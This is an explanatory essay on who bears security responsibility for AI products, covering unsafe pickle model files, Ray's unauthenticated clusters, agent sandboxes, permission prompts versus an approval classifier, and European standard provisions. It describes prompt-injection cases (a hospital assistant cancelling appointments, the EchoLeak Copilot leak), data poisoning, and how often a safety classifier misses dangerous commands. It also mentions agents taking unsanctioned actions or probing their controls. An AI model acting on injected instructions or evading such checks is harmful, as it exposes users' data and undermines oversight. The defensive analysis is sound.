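Pickle is the Python language's standard way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can make Python call almost any function. An attacker can therefore publish a working model whose file also runs a command on the computer of anyone who loads it. The command runs during loading, so testing the model's answers afterwards can't prevent it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise treating saved model weights from third parties as untrusted code, by scanning them and opening them in isolation.

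A safetensors file contains a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory. The format has no place for code, so nobody has to recognise a hostile file, which makes it the closest AI equivalent of the parameterised query. The loading program can still have bugs, but the format eliminates attacks that rely on the loader running code stored in the file.

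Switching to a data-only format takes modest work, most of it done once. Someone has to open each old pickle file in isolation to convert it. If a model needs custom code, its developer has to ship that code separately, where a reviewer can at least read it. Most providers could make the data-only format the only option. It doesn't protect against a poisoned model, though, because behaviour planted through training data is stored in the model's weights.

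### The Ray dispute

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. It was downloaded 15.3 million times in 30 days, including downloads by automated builds (pepy.tech, *ray*). Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in check on who submitted jobs. Anyone with network access to its control panel could use the cluster, as Saglam acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025), on the blog of Anyscale, the company behind Ray.

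Researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox discovered the problem in August 2023, and attackers have exploited it since that September, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. The CVE record has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and the label "Disputed" in NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The entry includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because its documentation says Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. According to TechTarget, the company fixed four other flaws reported at the same time but called this one a feature. Researchers at Oligo, another security firm, then described a campaign they named ShadowRay, in which attackers could reach victims' sensitive data and take over their computing power.

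Anyscale's reason for the design, according to Plushcap's summary of its reply, was that the security boundary lay around the outside of the cluster. It regarded authentication as a useful extra layer that it would add later. Ray is meant to run submitted code, so doing that can't count as an error. A customer who followed the documentation and kept outsiders off the network was protected from them.

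Many customers evidently did not keep strangers out of their Ray servers. After a break-in, CISA and its partners ask whether a security feature would have prevented it. Requiring a password or token would have stopped an outsider who had only the server's address, so by that test Ray's default was insecure, whether or not anyone calls it a vulnerability.

A later flaw showed that the boundary was also weaker than it looked. A developer who runs Ray on a laptop may reasonably think that nobody else can reach it. Ray tried to keep web pages out by rejecting any request whose User-Agent header, the line in which a browser identifies itself, began with "Mozilla". *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that a script running in Firefox or Safari can change that line. Researchers combined this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat the attacker's site and the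 laptop's Ray server as the same site. An attacker could then run commands on the laptop of a developer who visited a malicious page or merely received a malicious advertisement. Anyscale replaced the check in version 2.52.0, in November 2025. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it.

Saglam noted that a token would also have blocked this attack, because the hostile page can neither read nor guess it. Three months after the November fix, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) recorded a related vulnerability. Ray blocked browsers from sending two types of request but not a third, so a web page that could reach the control panel could delete jobs. The root cause was the missing authentication, but Anyscale was blocking one route of attack at a time, much as programmers once filtered SQL inputs one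 at a time.

Version 2.52.0 introduced token authentication, in which every machine and user of a cluster holds the same secret. Saglam had promised in a 2025 post that it would be "opt-out", but it shipped switched off, and users had to set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token` to turn it on. On the day of the release, the security company VulnCheck filed a new CVE record for an insecure default, with a severity of 9.3. The CVE programme rejected it within a week because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and it overlapped with the 2023 record. This reasoning is consistent if a vulnerability means a product failing to do what its maker promised, but it also lets the maker decide, through its documentation, whether a dangerous default counts as a flaw.

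Ray has now partly changed this default. Its documentation says that version 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, automatically creates and uses a token when a program starts its own local cluster. A user who starts a cluster by hand with `ray start --head` and has no token still gets an open cluster, with a warning. Version 2.61 will require a token for every cluster unless the user opts out. The newest release on PyPI, the Python package index, is 2.60.1, so clusters of several machines can still start without authentication nearly three years after the first record.

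On a single machine, the change requires almost no work from the user, which suggests that Anyscale could have made it much sooner. Larger clusters require more work. According to Ray's documentation for version 2.61, administrators who start machines by hand must copy the token to every machine, and a machine without it can't join the cluster. Monitoring tools need the token too. Anyscale plans to automate some of this work in the same version by having its launch tool, `ray up`, distribute the token. Customers will still have work to do because the token never expires and is sent unencrypted unless they add encryption.

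A new default also reaches only customers who upgrade. The most popular version of Ray in the last quarter accounted for 14% of downloads on pepy.tech, and almost half were of versions outside the top eight. Downloads are a poor guide to which clusters are running or exposed, but they suggest that a safer version takes a long time to replace older ones. Some customers can get protection from an intermediary such as Red Hat, which has added network isolation and authentication by default to the Ray clusters in its own AI platform.

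### Customer data and logs

No logging setting is clearly the most secure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want providers to record the prompts that reach a system so that attacks can be investigated, to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, and to treat those logs as sensitive data. In ordinary software, a record of who logged in and when is often enough to trace a break-in. With prompt injection, the evidence is the hostile text, and the log stores it alongside whatever confidential material the model was reading.

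If a provider deletes this text after a day, it may never be able to explain why an agent leaked a file, but keeping the text forever creates a store of customers' secrets for someone to steal. The guidelines don't set a retention period. A reasonable default would be to keep the text for a few weeks and to keep a plainer record of which tool the agent used, when and for whom, for much longer. Customers would be able to export both, and those who face patient attackers could choose to keep the text longer.

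The guidelines recommend only that providers tell users about training on customers' data, but they also say that attackers may be able to reconstruct a model's training data by querying the model. Training therefore adds a risk that customers don't need to take to use the product. Under the guidelines' own rule for riskier capabilities, it should be off until the customer agrees.

### An agent's files, network and accounts

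An agent that runs under a developer's own account can usually reach everything the developer can, including stored passwords and logged-in sessions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on this on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the advice. For higher-risk work, the agency recommends a sandbox, a closed environment that gives the agent only the resources its task needs. Network access should be off by default where possible, with a list of permitted connections. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials.

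The operating system enforces the sandbox, so an agent can't open files outside it even if it follows a malicious instruction. Limits on files and network access need to go together, because an agent that can read private files can send them out if it can also contact any website. A sandbox can still fail, and the agency warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them.

The agency's advice is for organisations that build or operate agents, and much of it reads like a hardening guide. Each operator would have to design a sandbox, write the list of connections and arrange the credentials. A provider could do most of this work once and ship it with the product.

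Providers have reason to hesitate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its coding agent, calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. For example, a coding agent that needs to download code libraries will fail at ordinary tasks without network access. A provider can reduce the setup work by permitting common library sources in advance. Customers who want extra access for unusual work will still have to configure it, and the guidelines would assign that responsibility to them.

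### Is asking the user a real protection?

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Claude Code's original default was to ask before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as safe but an obstacle to long tasks. Users who tired of the requests could turn off all the checks with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The name is a good warning, but a default doesn't protect users if it is so tiresome that they switch to the least safe setting.

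Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026. Most requests are for harmless commands, and if 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Judging that requires knowing how often they approve dangerous ones.

Hyrax, a software vendor, reports a test in which people reviewing commands caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people stop reading. A classifier that automatically judges each action before it runs caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse over time. Real users might be more careful with their own files than testers are, but they would have to catch several times as many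 dangerous commands to match the classifier.

Anthropic has since made the classifier the default on its individual and team plans, under the name auto mode. Enterprise and API customers still have to opt in, according to Hyrax. Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company ran these tests itself and benefits from the result, since it also reports that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. If the tests hold up, though, a default that prompts users less often is more secure, even though manual review looks stricter.

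Auto mode is a filter, and all filters miss some dangerous commands. If it misses 11% of them and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 50% chance of getting at least one through in six attempts (1 − 0.89^6 ≈ 50%). That is far better than a tired human would do, but much too weak to be the only protection for a company's passwords against a compromised agent. A sandbox limits what the missed commands can do, so the provider should ship both, with the sandbox on by default.

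Constant approval requests mostly shift the burden of security back to the customer. They also give the provider an excuse, because after an accident it can point out that the user clicked "approve". But the user wasn't equipped to judge the request, since checking a long shell command takes the kind of expertise that hardening guides assume, and the user has to do it dozens of times a day.

Approval requests can still work when they are rare and the user knows something the system doesn't. A clerk may know that the company has never paid a certain supplier, which no classifier can work out from the wording of an invoice. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about the approach rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A provider could ask once about the plan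 and again before a payment or deletion that nobody can undo, and let the sandbox handle everything else.

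## Who is responsible when an AI product is built from several companies' parts?

Most of the examples so far have involved one provider that controls the whole product, but many AI products combine parts from several companies. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment assistant from a software firm. The assistant reads patients' messages, books free slots and sends confirmations. The software firm wrote the assistant but rents the language model from another company, the model developer, through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). A stranger then sends a message that makes the assistant cancel fifty other people's appointments. The model developer has never seen the hospital's calendar, the software firm didn't train the model, and the hospital thought it had bought a finished product.

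In their 2023 guidelines, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the provider of an AI component should take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down the chain. They note that products with one provider and one user are increasingly uncommon. "Users" here means both the people at the end of the chain and any company that puts someone else's AI component into its own product. Both usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks in what they are using. The provider should fix the risks it can. For those that remain, it should tell users what they and their own users are accepting, and how to use the component safely.

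Under this rule, the software firm is both a user of the model and a provider to the hospital. The model developer is also a provider, and its responsibility extends to the hospital as well as the software firm, because the hospital uses the model through the firm's product.

The argument from visibility is convincing for flaws inside a component, since a hospital can't inspect the data that someone else used to train a model. But the model developer doesn't know that its model reads patients' messages, or which hospital systems the assistant can open. Some dangers arise only from how the parts are combined, and the software firm may be the only one of the three that can see them.

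The guidelines sort a provider's duties into four stages of a product's life:

- In secure design, the provider writes a threat model, checks that the task suits AI at all, investigates its suppliers and restricts what the system can do.
- In secure development, it controls its supply chain and documents its data, models and prompts.
- In secure deployment, it protects the model and its infrastructure, prepares for incidents and releases the product only after security tests.
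- In secure operation and maintenance, it monitors the system, manages updates and shares what it learns.

The software firm has to go through all four for the assistant, even if the model developer has already done so for the model. The agencies also expect it to hold suppliers to the standards it applies to its other software. A firm with twenty employees can't set terms for a large model developer, so in practice it can only choose another supplier or accept what it gets. The agencies advise being ready to switch for critical systems.

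### From guidelines to a European standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based a voluntary code on the guidelines and put it out for comment in 2024. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan to write a code and turn it into a global standard. Some of the others wanted mandatory requirements immediately. DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025, then took the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which published it as a technical specification in April. A revised version became a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December, after consultation with national standards bodies from more than 30 countries.

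ETSI's standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) groups 13 principles into five phases, adding end of life to the four stages set out in 2023.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate |
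| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

The standard divides those involved into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy or maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and affected entities are people and technologies outside it. Nearly all the duties fall on developers, system operators and data custodians, although end-users must help protect sensitive data.

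An organisation can belong to more than one group. The software firm is a developer, and also a system operator if it runs the assistant for the hospital under contract. The hospital is a system operator and the custodian of its patients' records. Many provisions begin with "Developers and System Operators", which could mean any of the three organisations in the example. When a duty falls on everyone in the chain, each can assume that another has done the work.

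In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Following the code is voluntary, but DSIT expects anyone who claims to follow it to meet at least every "shall". Developers "shall" publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a recipient check that a model file is the one the developer released. DSIT originally recommended hashes, then made them a requirement after the consultation. Developers only "should" give operators documentation of the system's design, because DSIT thought some would find this complicated. Sharing the findings of their security tests is also a recommendation.

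A developer can therefore meet every requirement without showing the software firm its design documents or test results. It must supply the information an operator needs to write guidance for end-users, but an engineer looking for weaknesses would want much more. The 2023 rule is based on the fact that users can't see into the components they buy, but the measures that would do most to help them see are optional.

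The drafting also seems to contain a slip. DSIT announced that it had raised the provision on continuously monitoring and reviewing infrastructure from "should" to "shall", but the code it published the same day still uses "should", as does the European standard.

### Passing on the threats that nobody can fix

Provision 5.1.3-2 requires developers to tell system operators about threats that the developers can't resolve, so that operators can include them in their own threat models. Operators must also tell end-users. The message should describe the risk, its possible impact and what the recipient can do about it. DSIT expanded the provision from a shorter draft version after respondents raised concerns.

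In the case of prompt injection, the model developer tells the software firm that the model may still follow instructions hidden in a message. The firm can then restrict the assistant to a fixed list of actions, or separate the part of the system that reads messages from the part that changes the calendar. The firm tells the hospital, which can decide that the assistant may book appointments but not cancel them. The hospital tells its patients, who can telephone instead but can't make the assistant any safer.

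A company can reasonably share responsibility by passing on a warning if the recipient can act on it. If the recipient can't, the warning mainly protects the sender, like a permission request that the user isn't equipped to judge.

The provision also lets the developer decide which problems it "cannot" resolve. The developer could treat a problem whose fix is expensive, or would slow the model down, the same way as one with no known solution. And because the warning is required ("shall") but its details are only recommended ("should"), one vague sentence in the terms of service might be enough to comply. An operator that wants more will have to ask for it in the contract.

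Another provision, 5.1.2-2, requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks, with no exception for attacks that have no complete fix. No seller of a product based on a language model could meet this requirement literally. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere that AI systems will remain at higher risk even with controls in place. The provision should probably be read as requiring the whole system to limit the damage when the model fails, with the warning covering the remaining risk. An auditor of the software firm would still have to decide how much damage is acceptable, because the standard gives no figure.

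### Two things the standard leaves out

None of the standard's 13 principles requires secure defaults. In 2023, the agencies wanted providers to make the most secure option the default for every setting. The nearest equivalents in the standard are duties to assess the risks of each new setting and to manage the risks of unnecessary features, such as a model's ability to read images when the product uses only text. A developer could assess a dangerous setting, record the assessment and ship the product with the setting switched on.

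DSIT said it kept detail out of the code to avoid being prescriptive. That would explain leaving out a list of approved settings, but the 2023 sentence was general and could easily have been included.

The standard doesn't require an accountable executive either, although leadership by senior executives was one of the three original principles of secure by design. Principle 4, on human responsibility, is about people overseeing the system's outputs. The only sentence about senior leaders comes before the principles and gives them responsibilities to help protect their own staff and infrastructure, without mentioning customers.

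In the UK, other documents may fill both gaps. DSIT describes the AI code as an addendum to its code for software makers. In its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), DSIT said it expected organisations to follow the software code and the Cyber Governance Code as a minimum. DSIT says the governance code sets out clear actions for directors, and the UK's sentence about senior leaders refers readers to it.

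ETSI kept the sentence but dropped the reference, and the standard's list of sources includes neither of the other UK codes. DSIT designed the AI code as one module in a set, but only that module became a European standard. A Polish or Portuguese company that adopts it gets only the AI provisions, and has to look elsewhere for rules on defaults and on who in management is responsible for security.

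### Who can do what in the hospital

The UK's official *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for DSIT, also describes a hospital with a chatbot for health advice and appointments. In that scenario, the hospital develops the chatbot itself using an outside company's model. Adding a software firm between the hospital and the model's developer makes it harder to say who should do what. The table below assigns each job to the organisations that are able to do it.

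| Problem | Prevent | Detect | Repair | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: a message tells the assistant to cancel other patients' appointments | The software firm, by letting the assistant change only the sender's own booking. The model developer can make success less likely | The software firm, from records of the assistant's actions. The hospital, from odd changes in the calendar | The software firm tightens the limits. The hospital restores the calendar | The model developer tells the firm, the firm tells the hospital, and the hospital tells staff and patients |
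| Excessive access: the assistant can open full medical records | The software firm, by building an assistant that needs only the calendar. The hospital, by refusing anything more | The hospital, from the access logs of its records system | The hospital withdraws the access. The firm makes the product work without it | The software firm lists the access that each function needs |
| Poisoned component: someone has tampered with the model's training data or with an add-on | The model developer for training data. The software firm for add-ons | The model developer, from its records of where the data came from. The firm, by testing, though a hidden trigger may not show up | The model developer retrains the model. The firm replaces the add-on. The hospital can only switch the assistant off | Whoever finds it tells the supplier, who tells the other customers |
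| Model update: a new version behaves differently | The model developer, by keeping the old version available. The software firm, by staying on it until tests are complete | The software firm, by running the same tests on both versions | The software firm goes back to the old version, if the model developer still offers it | The model developer tells the firm in advance, and the firm tells the hospital |

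The model developer has little control over the damage from prompt injection, because the designs that limit it belong in the software around the model, which in this example the software firm writes. A better model would help, but the hospital's calendar is safer if the assistant cannot cancel a stranger's appointment.

Excessive access is the only one of the four problems that the hospital can prevent by itself. ETSI requires both developers and operators to grant only the permissions a system needs and to assess the risks of those permissions. But the firm may ask for access to everything because that makes installation easier, and the hospital may agree because it assumes the firm knows what the assistant needs. Although the hospital makes the final decision, the firm has the knowledge to limit access, so the firm should ship an assistant that works with access to the calendar alone and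 require the hospital to request anything more.

Hashes give limited protection against poisoning. A customer can use a hash to detect that someone swapped or altered a model file in transit, but if an attacker planted bad examples in the training data, the developer releases a poisoned model with a valid hash. A firm that uses the model through an API never receives the file, so it can't check the hash. The provision that developers should document where public training data came from is more useful. ETSI recommends recording at least the source of each page and when the developer collected it, so that someone can later check whether a known poisoned page was in the data.

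The provisions on updates leave a gap. Operators "shall" tell end-users before updating a model. Developers "shall" notify operators of security updates, but for other model changes they only "should" help operators evaluate and respond, for example through previews and numbered versions. The hospital's supplier could therefore have a firm duty to announce a change in advance that it hears about only afterwards. A general duty on developers to supply "all necessary information" might cover this, but advance notice of model changes ought to be an explicit "shall" requirement. Because retraining has side effects, the software firm has to repeat its tests whether or not the developer considers the update security-related.

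The software firm can do the most across all four problems, so the hospital can reasonably hold it responsible for the whole product, including the parts it bought in. The firm can then pursue the model developer over faults in the model. This fits the 2023 rule, since the firm is the hospital's provider. The arrangement is awkward if the firm is small and the model developer is enormous, because the firm must answer to the hospital but has little power to demand information from the developer.

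### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can't update it, monitor it or switch it off, and often doesn't know who has it. Under the 2023 guidelines, providers should include automatic updates in every product, which makes little sense for a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

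ETSI warns that some of its provisions for developers apply less to systems with open-source models, and refers readers to its guide for the details. ETSI requires security updates only "where possible". Where they aren't possible, developers still need contingency plans to reduce the risk.

The developer of an open-weight model can still do all the work that comes before release, including documenting its training data, testing the model, publishing hashes, using a file format that can't carry code and describing known weaknesses. After release, it can publish a corrected version and announce the flaw publicly, though users may not see the announcement. Because it can't recall the model, a mistake made before release is permanent, which is a reason to demand more at that stage. But it would be unreasonable to hold the developer responsible for failing to monitor a hospital system it has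 never heard of.

If the software firm in the example downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the table changes. Nobody can alter the model without the firm's knowledge, so unexpected updates stop being a problem. The firm can also check the model's hash. But it has to watch for newly discovered flaws itself and replace the model when one is found. In one scenario in Sotiropoulos's guide, a small organisation gives away a legal model and sells support agreements. Such agreements would give the developer a list of customers to warn, so a hospital's supplier might sensibly pay for support even when the model is free.

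### Operators who change the model

If the hospital trains the model further on its own letters so that the assistant writes in the house style, it becomes a developer as well as an operator, and takes on a developer's duties to test and document the result. This is because DSIT widened its definition of a developer to include anyone who adapts a model or system, and ETSI kept this wording. ETSI notes that operators who change a system can also become providers under the EU's AI Act, which has legal consequences.

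That seems fair, because the original developer can't test a model it has never seen. But the standard doesn't say how much change counts as adaptation. Retraining a model on ten thousand letters plainly counts. Adding two sentences to the assistant's standing instructions might too, but nobody would expect a clinic that does so to take on all the duties of a model developer. Without a threshold, a supplier could also use any small change as an excuse to deny responsibility for a flaw that was already there.

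A better approach is to ask whether the flaw was there before the change. If the unaltered model fails in the same way, the original developer remains responsible. Otherwise, the organisation that made the change has to explain the failure. The test is imperfect because a change can make a rare fault common, but it is easy to run if the operator keeps a copy of the original model or the developer keeps the old version available. The operator also has to know what it changed. ETSI recommends that developers keep a log of changes to prompts and configuration, which would help to settle such disputes.

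### When is responsibility really shared?

Cloud computing companies often describe security as a "shared responsibility", in which the supplier protects the service and the customer secures its own use of it. Some division is unavoidable, since a hospital, for example, has to decide which of its employees may use the assistant. In 2023 the agencies told providers to state clearly which aspects of security users are responsible for.

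A contract can make someone responsible for a job they are unable to do. Making the hospital responsible for preventing prompt injection would not improve security, because the hospital controls neither the model nor the software around it. A contract can reasonably make the hospital responsible for removing the accounts of staff who leave, provided the product has a working way to remove them. Ray's old rule that customers must keep outsiders off the network falls between these cases, because customers could follow it but many didn't.

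ETSI says that where an outside company is responsible for AI risks within an operator's infrastructure, the operator should get assurance that the company can deal with them. There is no comparable provision for developers to check that operators can handle the work left to them. CISA and its partners suggested field tests for this purpose in ordinary software. A provider that watched three hospitals install its AI assistant would soon learn which of its instructions people can follow.

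The rules can also leave gaps in responsibility between companies. DSIT thinks the AI code probably does not cover organisations that sell models without developing or deploying them, although its other codes are likely to. The 2023 guidelines define a provider more broadly, to include an organisation that has someone else develop an AI system and supplies it under its own name. If the hospital buys its assistant from a reseller that puts its own brand on the software firm's work, the reseller seems to be a provider under the guidelines but may have no duties under the code.

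### People who are nobody's customer

Some of the fifty patients who lost their appointments had never used the assistant. They had booked by telephone, but the assistant could cancel their bookings because all bookings are in the same calendar. These patients have no contract with the software firm or the model developer, and nobody asked them to accept a risk.

DSIT created the group called "affected entities" after respondents pointed out that the term "end-user" left out people like these. But the definition covers only those whom an AI system, or a decision based on its output, does "not directly" affect. Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* interprets this as people whom an AI system affects only indirectly. Even on that generous reading, a telephone patient whose appointment the assistant cancelled belongs to neither group. The patient isn't an affected entity, because the effect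 was direct, and isn't an end-user, because the patient never used the assistant. DSIT can't have intended this, but the wording survived into the European standard.

A better definition wouldn't add much protection as things stand. Developers and operators "should" support end-users and affected entities during and after an incident, but this is a recommendation, not a requirement. They should also agree the process in contracts with end-users, but affected entities that aren't end-users have no such contract. Warnings under provision 5.1.3-2 also go only to end-users.

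Only the hospital knows who these patients are, so it has to contact them, but the other two organisations can make that possible. If the software firm records which bookings the assistant changed and on whose instructions, the hospital can find all fifty patients in a few minutes and restore their appointments. Without that record, the hospital may not learn who was affected until they arrive.

### Have the agencies handed the work back to adopters?

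In May 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published joint guidance on AI agents. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is mainly addressed to organisations considering using agents. It tells them never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It doesn't repeat the 2023 rule that providers should take responsibility for outcomes further down the supply chain.

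Several details support the view that the agencies have shifted the burden. Three of the guidance's five imagined incidents begin with an organisation giving an agent or one of its parts too much access. In one, attackers compromise an outside company's scheduling component inside a customer support agent, then reach billing and refunds. The agencies trace the damage to poor design, weak separation between systems and permissions that the agent checked only at start-up. They don't discuss what the component's maker should have done.

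The "secure by default" section, part of the deployment advice for vendors and operators, says agents should stop and ask a human when they are uncertain. That is good advice, but in 2023 "secure by default" referred to the settings a provider ships. An appendix also says organisations should use only components whose risks the owner "fully understands and accepts", but in 2023 the agencies started from the assumption that users usually can't understand those risks.

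However, the guidance labels each stage with its main audience. The design section is for developers, the development section is for developers and vendors, and the sections on deployment and operation are for vendors and operators. Developers are supposed to give every agent its own cryptographic identity, build in points where a human can intervene, and provide thorough logs by default. Providers therefore keep many duties, although the agencies have also added many for adopters.

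There is a good case for that addition. An agent's potential for harm depends largely on what it can reach, and the adopter decides that. The model developer can't know that a hospital has connected its assistant to the payroll system. Adopters also have a motive to be careless, because broad access saves time, as it does in the agencies' procurement example. And because prompt injection has no complete fix, one of the most effective protections is to keep agents away from tasks where a mistake would be serious. Only the adopter can make that choice, and it can do so without waiting for a supplier to improve its product.

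For agents specifically, the agencies also argue that many failures come from interactions between parts that each work as intended, so checking the parts separately won't reveal them. Whoever assembled the system therefore has to be responsible for examining the whole. That will often be a software firm, but an organisation that connects agents from four vendors has also assembled a system, which none of those vendors can test.

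The case is much weaker for some of the other duties. The guidance tells operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and to demand fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action. A hospital can't do either unless its suppliers have built the means into the product. The agencies themselves say compromised outside components can be very hard to detect because agents are so opaque. If the adopter has to do this work, the provider has to make it possible, preferably with features that a hospital's small IT team can switch on without writing software.

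The advice to stick to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is also hard to reconcile with what other official bodies write about AI. An appointment assistant handles patients' names and often the reasons for their visits, which most people would consider sensitive, so a cautious hospital might decide not to buy one. Yet ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists a hospital chatbot for health advice and appointment scheduling among the ordinary uses its guide covers. The two positions may be compatible, because a chatbot with a fixed set of actions carries less risk than an agent that plans its own steps. But a hospital manager would struggle to tell from a sales brochure which kind of product was on offer.

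The hospital can reasonably take responsibility for the choices that only it can make. It can give the assistant access only to the calendar, require staff to approve any cancellation the patient didn't request, and refuse to buy a product that doesn't record its own actions. To make even these choices well, it depends on the software firm and the model developer to tell it what the assistant can do, how it fails and what they have found in their tests.

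## What should a provider disclose about security, and what do providers disclose?

A hospital that buys an AI assistant can judge it only from what the suppliers choose to reveal. CISA and its partners made disclosure the second of their three principles and named it "radical transparency and accountability". They called it radical because few software makers publish anything detailed about how they build and maintain their products, so every company must work out product security on its own. They want a degree of openness that "will feel uncomfortable today".

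The agencies expect companies with few resources to learn from those with more, and customers and investors to compare products on security as well as price and features. They also think that openness makes a company settle its security decisions early. That seems plausible, since a company needs a threat model before it can publish one. If attackers break into the systems a company uses to build its software, the company should disclose the attack and what it changed afterwards, so that others can learn how to avoid a similar one.

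The agencies' long list of things makers should publish includes high-level threat models, the share of customers on the latest version, how many customers use multi-factor authentication, and the successes and setbacks of the company's security programme. The agencies say makers should also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that authorises outsiders to test every product, protects them from legal action if they follow the rules, and lets them publish what they find after a set time.

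CVE records should be correct and complete, above all in the root-cause field, because researchers use it to track which classes of flaw are common. The agencies warn that a high count isn't a sign of failure, and a company that publishes no records may not be looking for flaws. The agencies would rather see an analysis of past flaws. For example, if many of them were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other visitors' browsers run, the company should explain the cause, what it changed to prevent the whole class and whether the change worked.

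The agencies want makers to publish data on privileges that customers have granted but never use. This item on the list suits AI agents better than the software it was written for. The provider of a hosted agent can often see which tools each customer has connected and which ones the agent has called. If most customers let an agent delete files but almost none of the agents ever do, the provider has good evidence that deletion should be off by default.

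Much of this is a company's own word that its product is secure. The agencies accept that no single document proves this, and they want makers to support the claim with many documents.

### What each disclosure lets its reader do

| Disclosure | What the reader can do with it | What limits it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability policy | A researcher can test the product without fear of a lawsuit and knows when they may publish | The policy may not cover a model that someone has talked into misbehaving |
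| CVE record | A security team can check whether it uses the affected product and what to do | A hosted service may have no version number to check |
| Bill of materials | An operator can check whether its product contains a component that turns out to be compromised | An entry such as "public web data" identifies nothing |
| File hash | The recipient can confirm that a model file is the one the developer released | A poisoned model has a valid hash too |
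| Test results | A buyer can compare products and decide what to let an agent reach | The numbers depend on how hard the testers tried |
| Change notice | An operator can repeat its tests before users get the new version | The developer may not know which behaviour has changed |
| Customer logs | A customer can find out whether an attack reached it and what the attacker took | The useful logs contain confidential text |
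| Incident report | A victim can close the hole and look for other intruders | The victim may not be a customer, so the provider may have no contact there |

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. CISA and its partners want makers to keep one for every product, request the same information from their suppliers and pass it on to customers. They extend this to the data and models used in machine learning, but only in one sentence that doesn't say how much detail to give. Listing the model is easy and useful. If researchers find a hidden trigger in a popular open-weight model, a hospital with a bill of materials for its assistant can check whether the assistant is built on that model. Training data is much harder to list, because a list detailed enough to reveal a poisoned page may run to billions of entries. Few customers could use such a list, but the developer could keep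 it and answer questions about particular sources, which would serve customers nearly as well.

The agencies want makers to record security events by default, because many customers don't understand the value of logs until something has gone wrong. They also suggest testing the logs with professional break-in investigators, since few software developers have done that work and they may record the wrong things. What AI systems should log is not settled yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to examine how logging should change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at a NIST workshop stressed that responders need to see into deployed systems and to know which vendor is responsible for what.

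### When is a fooled model a vulnerability?

A CVE record describes a flaw in a particular product. Every current language model can be fooled by hostile text, so a record stating that one of them can be fooled would be true but useless. A sensible rule would be to issue a record when hostile text makes a product break a boundary that its customers relied on, for example by handing over their files. This would cover a leak even when nobody can point to a faulty line of code, but not a model that merely gives a wrong answer. The decision would also no longer depend on the maker's documentation, as it did when the CVE programme rejected the second Ray record.

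EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the process. Copilot answers questions using a company's email and documents. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an email from a stranger could make Copilot leak confidential data, and reported this privately to Microsoft. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, assigned it the record CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public in June. Microsoft said that it had affected no customers.

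Microsoft set a good precedent by recording this as a vulnerability when it could have dismissed it as a known limitation of language models. Publishing a record for a hosted service was also fairly new, because CVE records traditionally identify the versions customers need to replace. Microsoft had announced in 2024 that it would publish records for critical flaws in its cloud services, even though customers have nothing to replace.

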